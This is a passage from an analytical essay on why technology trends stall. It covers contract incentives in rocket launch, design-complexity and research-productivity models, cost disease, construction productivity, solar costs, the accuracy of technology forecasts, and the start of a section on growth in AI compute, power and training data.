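A monopsony weakens the reward for improvement in a different way. If the only customer needs eight rockets a year, a cheaper rocket won't sell more of them. The form of the contract can remove what incentive is left. A contractor's profit is roughly

profit = F + s · (T − C)

where F is an agreed fee, T the target cost, C the actual cost and s the share of any saving that the contractor keeps. Under a fixed price s is 1, so a contractor that saves $100 million keeps all of it. Under a contract that pays costs plus a fixed fee, s is 0, and the contractor keeps none.

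The saving can even reduce the contractor's later fees, because negotiators usually set the fee as a percentage of expected cost, which they estimate from past costs. At a 12.5% fee, saving $100 million would cut the fee on the next contract by $12.5 million.

Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average from 1970 to 2000, with little lasting improvement, while governments were the main customers. In 2006 NASA began to pay companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones in developing cargo flights to the space station. SpaceX, which also invested its own money, developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million, or $390 million including the smaller rocket that preceded it. According to a NASA report quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, the agency verified these costs. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*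 (2011) reports that the agency first estimated $3.98 billion for traditional contracting, about ten times the $390 million. After visiting the company, NASA staff corrected their inputs and got $1.38 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed price. About half of that difference is fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns, which they left out of the fixed-price figure, and much of the rest comes from assumptions such as a more efficient team. The cost model behind these estimates also had no commercial projects in its database, as NASA acknowledged elsewhere. The actual cost was still less than a third of the corrected cost-plus estimate, but SpaceX also had fewer layers of management and made more of its parts itself, so the contract doesn't explain the whole saving.

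Governments have a reason to reimburse a contractor's costs instead of paying a fixed price. When nobody knows how hard a project will be, a careful company will refuse a fixed price or add a large margin for risk, and an optimistic one may bid too low. Boeing accepted a fixed price for its Starliner crew capsule and has lost more than $2 billion on it. Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies NASA chose for cargo, never finished its vehicle.

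### Signs that were visible for decades

An analyst could easily have seen that the Bell System had no serious competitor, that rocket makers depended on a few government customers, and that many contracts paid whatever the work cost. But these conditions lasted for decades, through both fast and slow progress, so the analyst could not have used them to predict when a trend would stall.

The United States government gave a published warning in 1949, when it sued AT&T over its control of telephone equipment, but telecommunications had no clear date of stall between then and the company's breakup 35 years later. In rocket launch, the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer had analysed the weak cost incentives in American weapons contracts by 1962, about eight years before launch costs stopped falling. But cost-plus contracts also paid for the Saturn V, the Moon rocket that cut the launch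 cost per kilogram far below that of earlier American rockets.

Intel's dominance was a poor guide to when progress in processors would stall. Intel was dominant throughout the 1990s, when clock speeds rose rapidly. In June 2005, AMD filed an antitrust suit arguing that Intel's conduct harmed innovation, but AMD's own processors were very competitive at the time, and it was two more years before the mainstream core count reached four and stayed there. Concentration among suppliers of AI chips, which a later section covers, is an equally poor guide to when progress will stall.

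A more useful question is whether a newcomer could reach customers without the dominant firm's permission. Newcomers could do so in disk drives but not in telephone equipment before the courts intervened. Even this test requires information that companies may hide. For example, Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives only in the 1990s, about sixty years after the work it describes.

The end of a stagnant period can be just as hard to recognise. In May 2011, a House Science Committee document pointed out that NASA had spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a demonstration flight to the space station. SpaceX's Dragon capsule arrived there a year later.

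## Why do some technologies need ever more effort or money for the same gain?

In 2014 chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Rising complexity may explain this increase. Performing a string quartet takes as much labor as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen many times over. This is cost disease, in which productivity growth elsewhere in the economy pushes up wages. Either complexity or cost disease can flatten a trend long before it nears a physical limit, though more research can still produce progress in a complex technology.

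### Parts that affect one another

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of a technology whose parts depend on one another. Each component has its own cost, and changing one also changes the costs of some others. A warehouse that replaces its forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, may have to move its shelves and packing tables. A component and the others it affects form a cluster, and d is the number of components in the cluster. Each attempt at innovation then has four steps:

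1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the other components in its cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total, and otherwise keep the old ones.

A second number, γ, measures how hard it is to find a cheap version of a single component. If γ = 1, every cost between zero and the maximum is equally likely, so one randomly drawn version in ten costs less than a tenth of the maximum. If γ = 2, only one in a hundred does.

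Suppose γ = 1 and a component that affects nothing else costs 10% of its maximum. A new draw has a 10% chance of costing less. If three components have to change together and each costs 10% of its maximum, the chance that three new draws add up to less than the current total is 0.3³/6, or 0.45%. Once the costs have halved, the chance falls to 5% for the single component and to 0.056%, an eighth of what it was, for the cluster of three.

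A successful attempt lowers the cost by a roughly constant percentage on average, so progress slows because successes become rarer. If c is the total cost and t the number of attempts,

dc/dt ≈ −K · c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant that depends on the design. After many attempts, c is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)). The number of components affects K but not the exponent, so a technology with more parts takes longer to get going but doesn't have a lower learning rate in the long run. When clusters differ in size, a number called the design complexity, d*, replaces d in the exponent.

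| γ × d* | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 16% | 16 times |
| 6 | 11% | 64 times |

When γ × d* = 3, each doubling of attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, which is a 21% fall. This is close to the usual experience curve if attempts grow in step with production. *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy* (Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan, 2009) cites a survey of 108 studies with an average learning rate of 19%. The agreement doesn't test the model, because some value of γ × d* will match any learning rate.

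### One part that holds up the rest

Designers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. The easiest way is through the smallest cluster that contains the component. The bottleneck is the component whose smallest cluster is largest, and the size of that cluster is the design complexity d*.

Suppose a design has seven components that cost the same at first, and γ = 1. Designers can improve six of them through clusters of two, but the seventh affects three others and improves only when all four change at once. By the formula, after a hundredfold increase in attempts, each of the six costs a tenth as much as before and the seventh costs about a third as much, so the seventh's share of the total cost grows from 14% to 35%. After a 10,000-fold increase, its share is 62%, and the whole technology improves at nearly the pace of its slowest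 component.

In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, designs with a single bottleneck improved irregularly, with long flat periods between large drops in cost. Designs with several equally slow parts improved more smoothly. A flat decade is weaker evidence of a stall in a technology with one bottleneck, because trends in the model can resume after such pauses.

The model sets no limit on improvement, so cost keeps falling as the total number of attempts grows. As with any experience curve, though, the decline can slow over time. If γ × d* = 3 and the total number of attempts grows by 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year. If designers instead make the same number of attempts every year, the total grows by only about 5% in the twentieth year, and cost falls by 1.6% that year.

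Engineers don't search at random, and they often redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both points, and in 2009 they had not compared the complexity of any real design with its history. In 2017 Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee ran a rough version of that test on 27 technologies by counting six keywords in their patents that suggest interacting parts. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count. This supports the idea, but a keyword count is a crude measure of how parts interact.

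### Eighteen times the research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity directly. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of American men with a university degree. For semiconductors, it adds up the research of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers. Their combined research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year.

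They repeated the calculation for American crop yields from 1969 to 2009, with two definitions of research.

| Crop | Growth in seed research | Change in research productivity | Growth including crop protection | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | fell 19-fold | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
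| Wheat | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold |

Research productivity fell by similar amounts in chips and maize, but chips made far more progress. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell 18-fold, so it halved about once every five doublings. Maize yields took more than forty years to double once, and research productivity fell at least 12-fold in that time. Research productivity therefore fell much less per doubling in chips than in maize, and its total fall was similar because transistor counts doubled many more times.

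These figures also suggest that a stall of this kind would begin when research effort stopped growing. If chip research had stayed at its 2014 level and the same relationship had held, growth in transistor counts would have taken about 15 years to fall from 35% a year to half that. Rising effort doesn't help much in predicting when a trend will stall, since in chips it was visible for four decades while the trend continued. But it is a reason to watch the research budget. A forum essay, *Draft for comment*, makes the related point that ideas becoming harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation.

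Progress may also take more effort because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who co-wrote the chip study) called this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he showed that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. Spending totals can't separate this effect from design complexity, or from the possibility that people make the easiest discoveries first.

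### What counts as research?

The 18-fold figure depends on which research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold fall in research productivity with the narrowest definition of chip research and a 26-fold fall with the broadest. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up that did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Companies also research things other than chips. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010. The narrow definitions adjust for this with patent shares, which is reasonable but imprecise.

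If early records miss research that later ones include, effort will seem to have grown faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared, but they admit the risk remains. Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. If ideas grow only with the square root of effort, an extreme assumption, the 18-fold fall for chips becomes about 4-fold. None of these corrections removes the decline.

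For crops, I think the definition of progress matters more. Bloom and colleagues count progress as constant when yields grow by the same percentage each year, and they concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Yields tend to rise along a straight line, so their percentage growth slows even when the yearly gain stays the same. In maize, this slowing accounts for a factor of about two in the 52-fold fall in research productivity, and the 23-fold rise in seed research accounts for the rest.

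In the summary of the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". This overstates the 2017 figures, in which cotton is an exception if crop protection counts as research. Cancer research productivity, measured as years of life saved per publication, also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

### Why the quartet gets more expensive

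In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why the performing arts were always short of money. Their best-known example, retold in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, is a Beethoven string quartet, which takes four musicians as long to play now as when he wrote it. An ensemble still has to raise wages as other employers do, or its musicians will leave for better-paid jobs.

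A hypothetical economy has 100 workers who make chairs or play in quartets. Labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage. A quartet gives one concert a day. Output per chair-maker grows 2% a year, doubling in 35 years, and people always want 80 chairs for every concert.

| | At the start | 35 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | $200 | $400 |
| Chairs per worker per day | 20 | 40 |
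| Cost of a chair | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of a concert | $800 | $1,600 |
| Workers who are musicians | 50 | 67 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 1% a year | 0.67% a year |

The concert doubled in price only because chair-making improved. Growth slowed, even though nobody became less productive, because more of the workforce moved into concerts, where productivity doesn't improve. A concert still costs four days' wages, so people can afford it as easily as before. Whether this counts as a stall depends on the metric, since the concert's price rises in dollars but stays flat in hours of work.

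*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006) tested this on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted. The encyclopedia article *Baumol effect* quotes Nordhaus's finding that price declines matched productivity trends "almost percentage-point for percentage-point". The shift towards the slow industries lowered overall growth. Their real output also fell relative to the rest, so buyers did not keep the proportions fixed, unlike in my example.

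Part of that match comes from how productivity is calculated. Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index rises one point too fast, measured productivity grows one point too slowly, and the two will seem related even if they aren't. The direction of the result is still very plausible, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

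### Has building really become less productive?

Construction is the most disputed case. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, however, finds that construction workers produced about as much in 2023 as in 1948. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

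The 40% fall depends almost entirely on the price index used for construction. From 1950 to 1969, that index rose as fast as general prices, about 2.4% a year. From 1970, it rose by 5.5% a year, while general prices rose by 3.4%. Over fifty years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 2.7. If analysts use the general index for construction too, the 40% fall becomes a rise of around 60%, and construction nearly keeps pace with the rest of the economy.

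The dispute is over whether the construction index misses improvements in buildings. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided prices by counting houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per employee each year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But houses became larger, so the floor area built per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Floor area doesn't capture better insulation or wiring. However, Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated the bias from unmeasured quality and found it too small to change the conclusion that construction productivity has grown slowly, even under generous assumptions.

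Other researchers built more accurate price indexes for parts of the industry and found smaller declines in some and modest growth in others. I think productivity in construction has been roughly flat for fifty years and the 40% fall is probably exaggerated. That is still a stall, because until the late 1960s productivity grew faster in construction than in the whole economy.

Cost disease explains why flat productivity made buildings expensive. Construction pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than average pay, so builders' wages were mostly keeping up with wages elsewhere. But cost disease doesn't explain why productivity stopped growing. Goolsbee and Syverson rule out a lack of investment, since the industry's capital grew 7.8-fold from 1950, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. They also found that states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share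 of the work, so something may be stopping better firms from expanding. Garcia and Molloy found the largest productivity declines in places where housing supply was most constrained, especially those with long waits for permits, so regulation probably played a part.

Published warnings of the stall in construction came late. The earliest study that Goolsbee and Syverson cite on the decline appeared in 1981, about eleven years after the decline began. Baumol and Bowen had described the mechanism of cost disease in 1966, but construction was then improving quickly, and an analyst would have had no reason to group it with activities where productivity grows slowly, such as string quartet performance.

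### When the slow part takes over

Bottlenecks and cost disease have the same effect on a product's cost, because the part that improves slowly becomes a larger and larger share of the total. Ferioli and colleagues describe this with a composite experience curve. In its simplest form, a share a of the starting cost C₀ follows an ordinary experience curve and the rest never changes:

C = C₀ · [a · (x/x₀)^(−b) + (1 − a)]

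where x is cumulative production, x₀ is its starting value and b sets the learning rate. Now suppose that production grows fast enough for 80% of the cost to fall by 20% a year, while the other 20% stays fixed.

| Year | Total cost (start = 100) | Fixed part's share | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 46 | 43% | 11% |
| 10 | 29 | 70% | 6% |
| 15 | 23 | 88% | 2.5% |
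| 20 | 21 | 96% | 0.9% |

The cost never falls below 20. The last column is the improving part's share of the cost multiplied by 20%, so anyone who knows the shares and the rate can calculate it. The fixed part reaches half of the total after

ln(a / (1 − a)) / −ln(1 − r)

years, where r is the yearly fall in the improving part. Here that is about six years. If 90% of the cost fell by 10% a year, it would take 21 years.

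A chart of the total cost alone would give much less warning. Ferioli and colleagues fitted gas turbine prices with a single experience curve, in which the cost falls by 13% with each doubling of cumulative production. They also fitted a composite curve, in which 80% of the starting cost falls by 24% per doubling and the other 20% is fixed. Both curves fit very well. If cumulative production grows a thousandfold, the cost falls to about a quarter of its starting level on both curves. After another thousandfold increase, it is 6% of the starting level on the single curve and 20% on the composite curve. Ferioli and colleagues chose the 80% because it fitted best, not from the turbines' actual costs, so the price history can't show whether part of the cost is fixed.

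A breakdown of the costs is more informative. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecast for one type of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. Its metal plates are 51% of the cost of a cell and get 18% cheaper with each doubling of production. After a thousandfold increase in production, the plates would be only 24% of the cost, and further savings would depend mostly on parts that improve more slowly.

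Splitting a product into parts can also make a forecast too pessimistic. In one set of studies that Ferioli and colleagues review, the cost of making wind turbines fell by an average of 7% per doubling, the cost of installed turbines by 9% and the cost of their electricity by 13%. A better blade may cost more to make but produce enough extra electricity to pay for itself.

### Solar modules and the rest of the system

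Ferioli and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the cost of solar modules might flatten as materials became a larger share of it. But module prices kept falling quickly. Silicon was not a fixed cost, because manufacturers learned to use much less of it. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that modules used around 16 grams per watt in the early 2000s and about 2 grams two decades later.

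The effect is clearer in complete home solar systems. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that a typical American system cost $7.53 per watt in 2010 and $2.71 in 2020, in 2019 dollars. The cost of modules fell from roughly $2.50 to $0.41, or about 16% a year. The cost of everything else, including wiring, labour, permits and finding customers, fell from about $5.00 to $2.30, or 7 to 8% a year. Modules therefore went from a third of the total cost to 15%, so even free modules would have made a 2020 system only 15% cheaper.

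An analyst could have known from the one-third share in 2010 that cheaper modules alone could not keep the price falling quickly for long. But an analyst who treated the other costs as fixed would have forecast a floor of about $5 per watt, nearly twice what the system cost ten years later. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's international data, the other investment costs of solar power fell as fast as module costs, while those of wind power did not fall, so their forecast of a cost floor for wind is much better supported than the $5 floor for solar.

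Forecasters can estimate years ahead how much of a technology's cost will come from parts that are slow to get cheaper, but the size of the stall depends on whether that slow pace continues. The price history of those parts is the best available guide, so a forecaster needs one for each large component of the cost.

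## Which warning signs were visible beforehand, and how often did they mislead?

The table lists eleven stalls from the earlier sections, followed by four predicted stalls that have not happened. Lead time is the number of years from the first published warning to the stall. A negative number means the warning came after the stall.

| Metric | Main cause | First published warning | Stall | Lead time | Same sign without a stall |
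|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam plant efficiency | Physical limit (materials) | 1824, Carnot's bound | 1960 | 136 | Efficiency rose for decades under the same bound |
| Quality of audio formats | Buyers had enough | 1949, sampling theorem | 1982 | 33 | None found |
| Processor clock speed | Physical limit (heat) | 1974, Dennard and colleagues | 2004 | 30 | Chips overheated in the 1980s until CMOS solved it |
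| Air speed record | Nobody paid for more | Mid-1950s, "thermal barrier" | 1976 | About 20 | The record almost doubled after 1956 |
| Airliner speed | Fuel cost, then regulation | 1965, sonic boom report | 1976 | 11 | None found |
| Launch cost per kilogram | Few customers, cost-plus contracts | 1962, Peck and Scherer | 1970 | 8 | Similar contracts paid for the Saturn V |
| Compact camera pixels | Buyers had enough | 2007, Pogue's poster test | 2012 | 5 | Phone cameras later went from 12 to 48 megapixels |
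| Cores in mainstream Intel chips | Weak competition, in part | 2005, AMD's lawsuit | 2007 | 2 | Intel also dominated the 1990s |
| Wheat yields, northwest Europe | Economic ceiling, climate | 1998, Calderini and Slafer | About 1996 | −2 | Nebraska maize rose at 84% of its potential |
| New drugs per year | Regulation, harder research | 1970, studies of rising costs | 1959 | −11 | Transistor counts grew despite rising research costs |
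| US construction productivity | Disputed | 1981 | 1970 | −11 | None found |
| Optical lithography | Announced physical limit | 1977 | No stall | | |
| Transistor size | No known solutions | 1999, Red Brick Wall | No stall at the predicted date | | |
| Yearly solar additions | Assumed levelling off | Successive yearly forecasts | No stall | | |
| AI time horizons | Fitted ceiling | February 2026 | None by October 2026 | | |

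Someone had published a warning before eight of the eleven stalls, and the median lead time across all eleven was eight years. But the warnings with the longest lead times were of little practical use. Carnot's bound and the sampling theorem gave no date, and the 1974 warning about clock speed was a remark about leakage that mostly concerned memory chips. In 1999, five years before the clock-speed stall, Borkar published figures an engineer could have planned with.

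Few of the warnings named a date, and most of those that did were wrong. Davari and his co-authors came close on clock speed. The dates forecast for the end of optical lithography, the Red Brick Wall, the levelling-off of solar additions and the slowdown in AI time horizons all passed without a stall, though the AI forecast is only eight months old.

### What an analyst can learn from each sign

**Distance to a limit.** If an analyst can calculate the limit, this sign shows that a stall will come and sometimes when. For a metric y that grows by a share g each year towards a limit L, the time left is

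t = ln(L/y) / ln(1 + g)

If the estimate of the limit L is wrong by a factor F, the predicted date of reaching it moves by ln F / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate. In Borkar's projection, chip power grew by about 31% a year, so doubling the practical limit would have delayed the date by less than three years. For a metric that grows 2% a year, a 20% error in the limit moves the date by about nine years. Limits therefore predict the end of fast trends more precisely than the end of slow ones.

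A fast trend doesn't make up for a badly wrong estimate of its limit. The limit announced for optical lithography in 1977 was 37 times larger than the features chipmakers later printed with 193-nanometre light. At a 30% reduction in feature size per generation, that is an error of about ten generations. In steam plants, the calculable limit was correct, but the cost of better steel stopped the trend first.

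One warning sign is that a supporting variable stops scaling. Supply voltage almost stopped falling about three years before clock speed stalled. But voltage had also been flat until the mid-1990s, and clock speed rose quickly anyway because chips then used little enough power to absorb the increase in power use. The sign gives a rough date for a stall only when we also know how far the technology is from a limit.

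One warning sign is that parts whose costs fall slowly make up a growing share of the total cost. Forecasters can use this to estimate when the overall decline will stall and how low the total cost can go, provided the costs of those parts keep falling slowly. That condition has held for wind power so far, but it failed for American home solar systems.

The chip industry's roadmap used red cells to mark problems with no known solution, and engineers solved most of them. The roadmap gave a false alarm about transistor size and did not warn that clock speed would stall. An analyst therefore cannot tell from red cells whether or when a stall will come without also knowing what the proposed solutions could achieve.

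**A shrinking premium for quality** can show that one group of buyers has all the quality it wants, but not when makers will stop improving the product. Premiums also fall because costs fall, as in music streaming, and buyers can find new uses for the extra quality, as they did for large disks.

Rising research effort per gain explains only why a trend would be vulnerable if research budgets stopped growing. In chips, this sign was present through four decades of steady progress.

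A lack of entrants or customers explains why a technology stalls but not when, since these conditions lasted for decades in telephone equipment and rocket launch. A change in them may be more informative. The breakup of the Bell System and NASA's fixed payments for cargo flights both helped mark the end of a slow period.

### How accurate are technology forecasts?

The table includes only warnings that somebody later found interesting. A few researchers have instead checked whole lists of old forecasts. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, had called very likely by that year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by method, horizon and seven other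 attributes. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended that work to 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects that included energy, population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of which was a novel.

| Study | Forecasts judged | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
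|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight judges rated it a good prediction, on average | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to about 20 | Event came within 30% of the horizon either side of the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 | 10 or more | The same | Better than a guess at every horizon |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

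Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but the two figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues count a 20-year forecast as correct if the event happens between years 14 and 26, so an event that comes very early is a miss. Kott and Perconti accept anything that existed by 2020, including an experimental system that no army had adopted. Their ten judges were all senior civilian scientists of the US Army, and Kott and Perconti themselves worked at the Army Research Laboratory, whose long-term planning depends on forecasts like these. But they also made the forecasts harder to meet by deleting caveats from the original forecasts, so that "possible" became "will be available".

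The studies agree more closely about method. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins also found that both quantitative and qualitative trend forecasts were more accurate than expert opinion. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an intermediate study by Mullins in 2012 verified 1,055 forecasts and found that six of eight methods beat a random guess, with numeric trends outperforming opinion.

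Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were much less accurate beyond ten years, while Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and longer. These findings can both be true if forecasts lose most of their accuracy in the first decade. Mullins left out shorter forecasts, so she could not have detected that loss.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident in *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that the innovations on their main list were very likely. They gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%, so those on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. About 45% of the main list came true. Muehlhauser allows for a softer reading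 of their words but considers them overconfident on that reading too.

Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication correct, compared with less than half in other fields. He suggests that steady improvements in capability and cost were already visible in computing by 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

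Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that a writer in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than happened. Only electronics would have exceeded the projection. This is Kay's judgement, not a measurement, but the stalls in new drugs and air speed fit it well. Kahn and Wiener were writing just as several long trends were ending.

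These studies still show little about whether forecasters can foresee a stall. Most of the forecasts concern whether and when something will appear, whereas a stall is a change in the rate of improvement. Because most trends continue, a method that always extends the trend can score well without ever warning of a stall. If 20% of trends stall, it will be right about the other 80%. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially, as they do in most stalls. A later review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), started with 5,498 search results, found 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation, and reported that researchers have not agreed on a best method.

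The evidence itself also has problems. Muehlhauser works for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the 2018 study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he could learn little from any of these exercises. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and many used wording too vague to check. He also found the baseline of random guesses unconvincing, and without a good baseline, a high hit rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts she had judged specific enough to assess, and the ones she verified may differ from the rest.

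### Predicting improvement rates from patents

Patents offer a way to estimate a technology's rate of improvement without a long performance series. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee calculated how central each patent is in the citation network, based on how many chains of citations run through it. Across about 30 technologies, those whose patents were more central on average tended to improve faster. When they left some technologies out and predicted their improvement rates from a fit to the others, the predictions matched the measured rates fairly well.

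Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) then applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which cover about 97% of American patents. The estimated improvement rates range from about 2% to over 200% a year, and more than 80% of the technologies fall below 25%. This sample is much broader than the famous cases and suggests that trends as fast as computing's are unusual. But nobody has measured the actual rates of most of these technologies, so confidence in their estimates depends on the good result for 30 of them.

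The test also concerns technologies the model has not seen, which is a different problem from detecting a change in a familiar trend. The method gives each technology a single average rate and has no term for when that rate will change. A better test for stalls would use only patents available in, say, 1995 and check whether the estimated rate for processors had begun to fall before 2004.

### Hindsight and selection

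The warnings in the comparison table were found by starting from known stalls and looking back. Engineers publish constantly about limits, so someone who already knows that clock speed stalled will probably find an old paper that mentioned leakage. An engineer in 1974 had no reason to single out leakage from all the other problems in the literature. The National Academies describe the same effect with Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, where useful data look obvious once people know what happened.

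False alarms are harder to find, because few people write histories of problems that engineers solved on time. The lithography case is well documented only because Henderson interviewed the people involved. The eight entries in the last column that describe misleading signs are therefore a minimum.

Studies of continuing trends have the opposite bias, as Farmer and Lafond's cost database did. In *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, Alberth (2006) tested experience curves on past data and found them effective, with little bias when he measured errors on a logarithmic scale. But he focused on technologies that continued to grow, and he acknowledged that all of them had reached some level of success.

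Kahn and Wiener's list avoids some of this because they wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes, but it includes only innovations they thought of. Kott and Perconti call the lack of evidence on missed technologies a profound limitation of their study, because failing to predict something can be as serious as predicting it wrongly. The equivalent error for stalls is failing to warn of one, and stalls that nobody warned of are the least likely to become case studies.

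### From a sign to a probability

Suppose that 20 of 100 trends will stall within some period, and that a certain sign appears before 80% of stalls but also in 30% of the trends that continue. The sign will appear in 16 of the 20 trends that stall and in 24 of the 80 that don't. An analyst who sees it is therefore looking at one of 40 trends, of which 16 will stall, so the chance of a stall is 40%. In general,

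P(stall | sign) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s the share of stalls that the sign precedes, and f the share of continuing trends that also show it. The base rate of 20% is a little above what the AI Impacts list implies over five years, and that list probably overstates how often trends stop. No one has measured s or f for any of the seven signs, so the other figures are illustrative.

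| Situation | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|
| The example above | 40% |
| The sign is absent | 7% |
| The base rate is 8% | 19% |
| The sign precedes 60% of stalls and 50% of continuations | 23% |
| The sign precedes only 5% of continuations | 80% |
| Two independent signs, each as good as in the example | 64% |

In the fourth row, hindsight makes the sign look more reliable than it is, and correcting for this leaves the chance of a stall barely above the base rate. Rising research effort may be a similarly weak sign, or a weaker one. If it accompanies almost every mature trend, whether or not the trend stalls, seeing it leaves the chance of a stall at the base rate of about 20%.

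Looking for more signs helps less than the last row suggests, because signs are seldom independent. Flat voltage and rising heat both came from leakage, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. Reducing false alarms helps more. Even a sign that preceded every stall would indicate only a 45% chance of a stall if 30% of continuing trends also showed it.

A 40% chance of a stall can be enough to act on. If a stall would cost a company $100 million and a backup plan that prevents the loss costs $10 million, the plan is worth buying if the chance of a stall is above 10%.

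## Could growth in AI's computing power, electricity and data stall?

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The largest training run of publicly known size was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

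In 2018 Ryan Carey argued on the AI Impacts site that, because of its cost, an even faster trend, a doubling every three and a half months, could last at most ten more years. Growth has since been slower, but none of the inputs in the table had stalled by November 2026.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | Kind of limit | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | Length of runs, AI companies' share of the world's chips | One-off gains that run out | 2018 |
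| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold a year | Packaging and memory factories | Queue that money and time can clear | 2024 |
| Chips' energy efficiency | 1.3-fold a year | About 200 times a 2022 chip | Physical bound | 2005 |
| Power of the largest site | 2-fold a year or more | Grid connections and generators | Queue, which several smaller sites can bypass | 2024 |
| Training text | 2.4-fold a year | Human writing on the web | Component that another can replace | 2022 |

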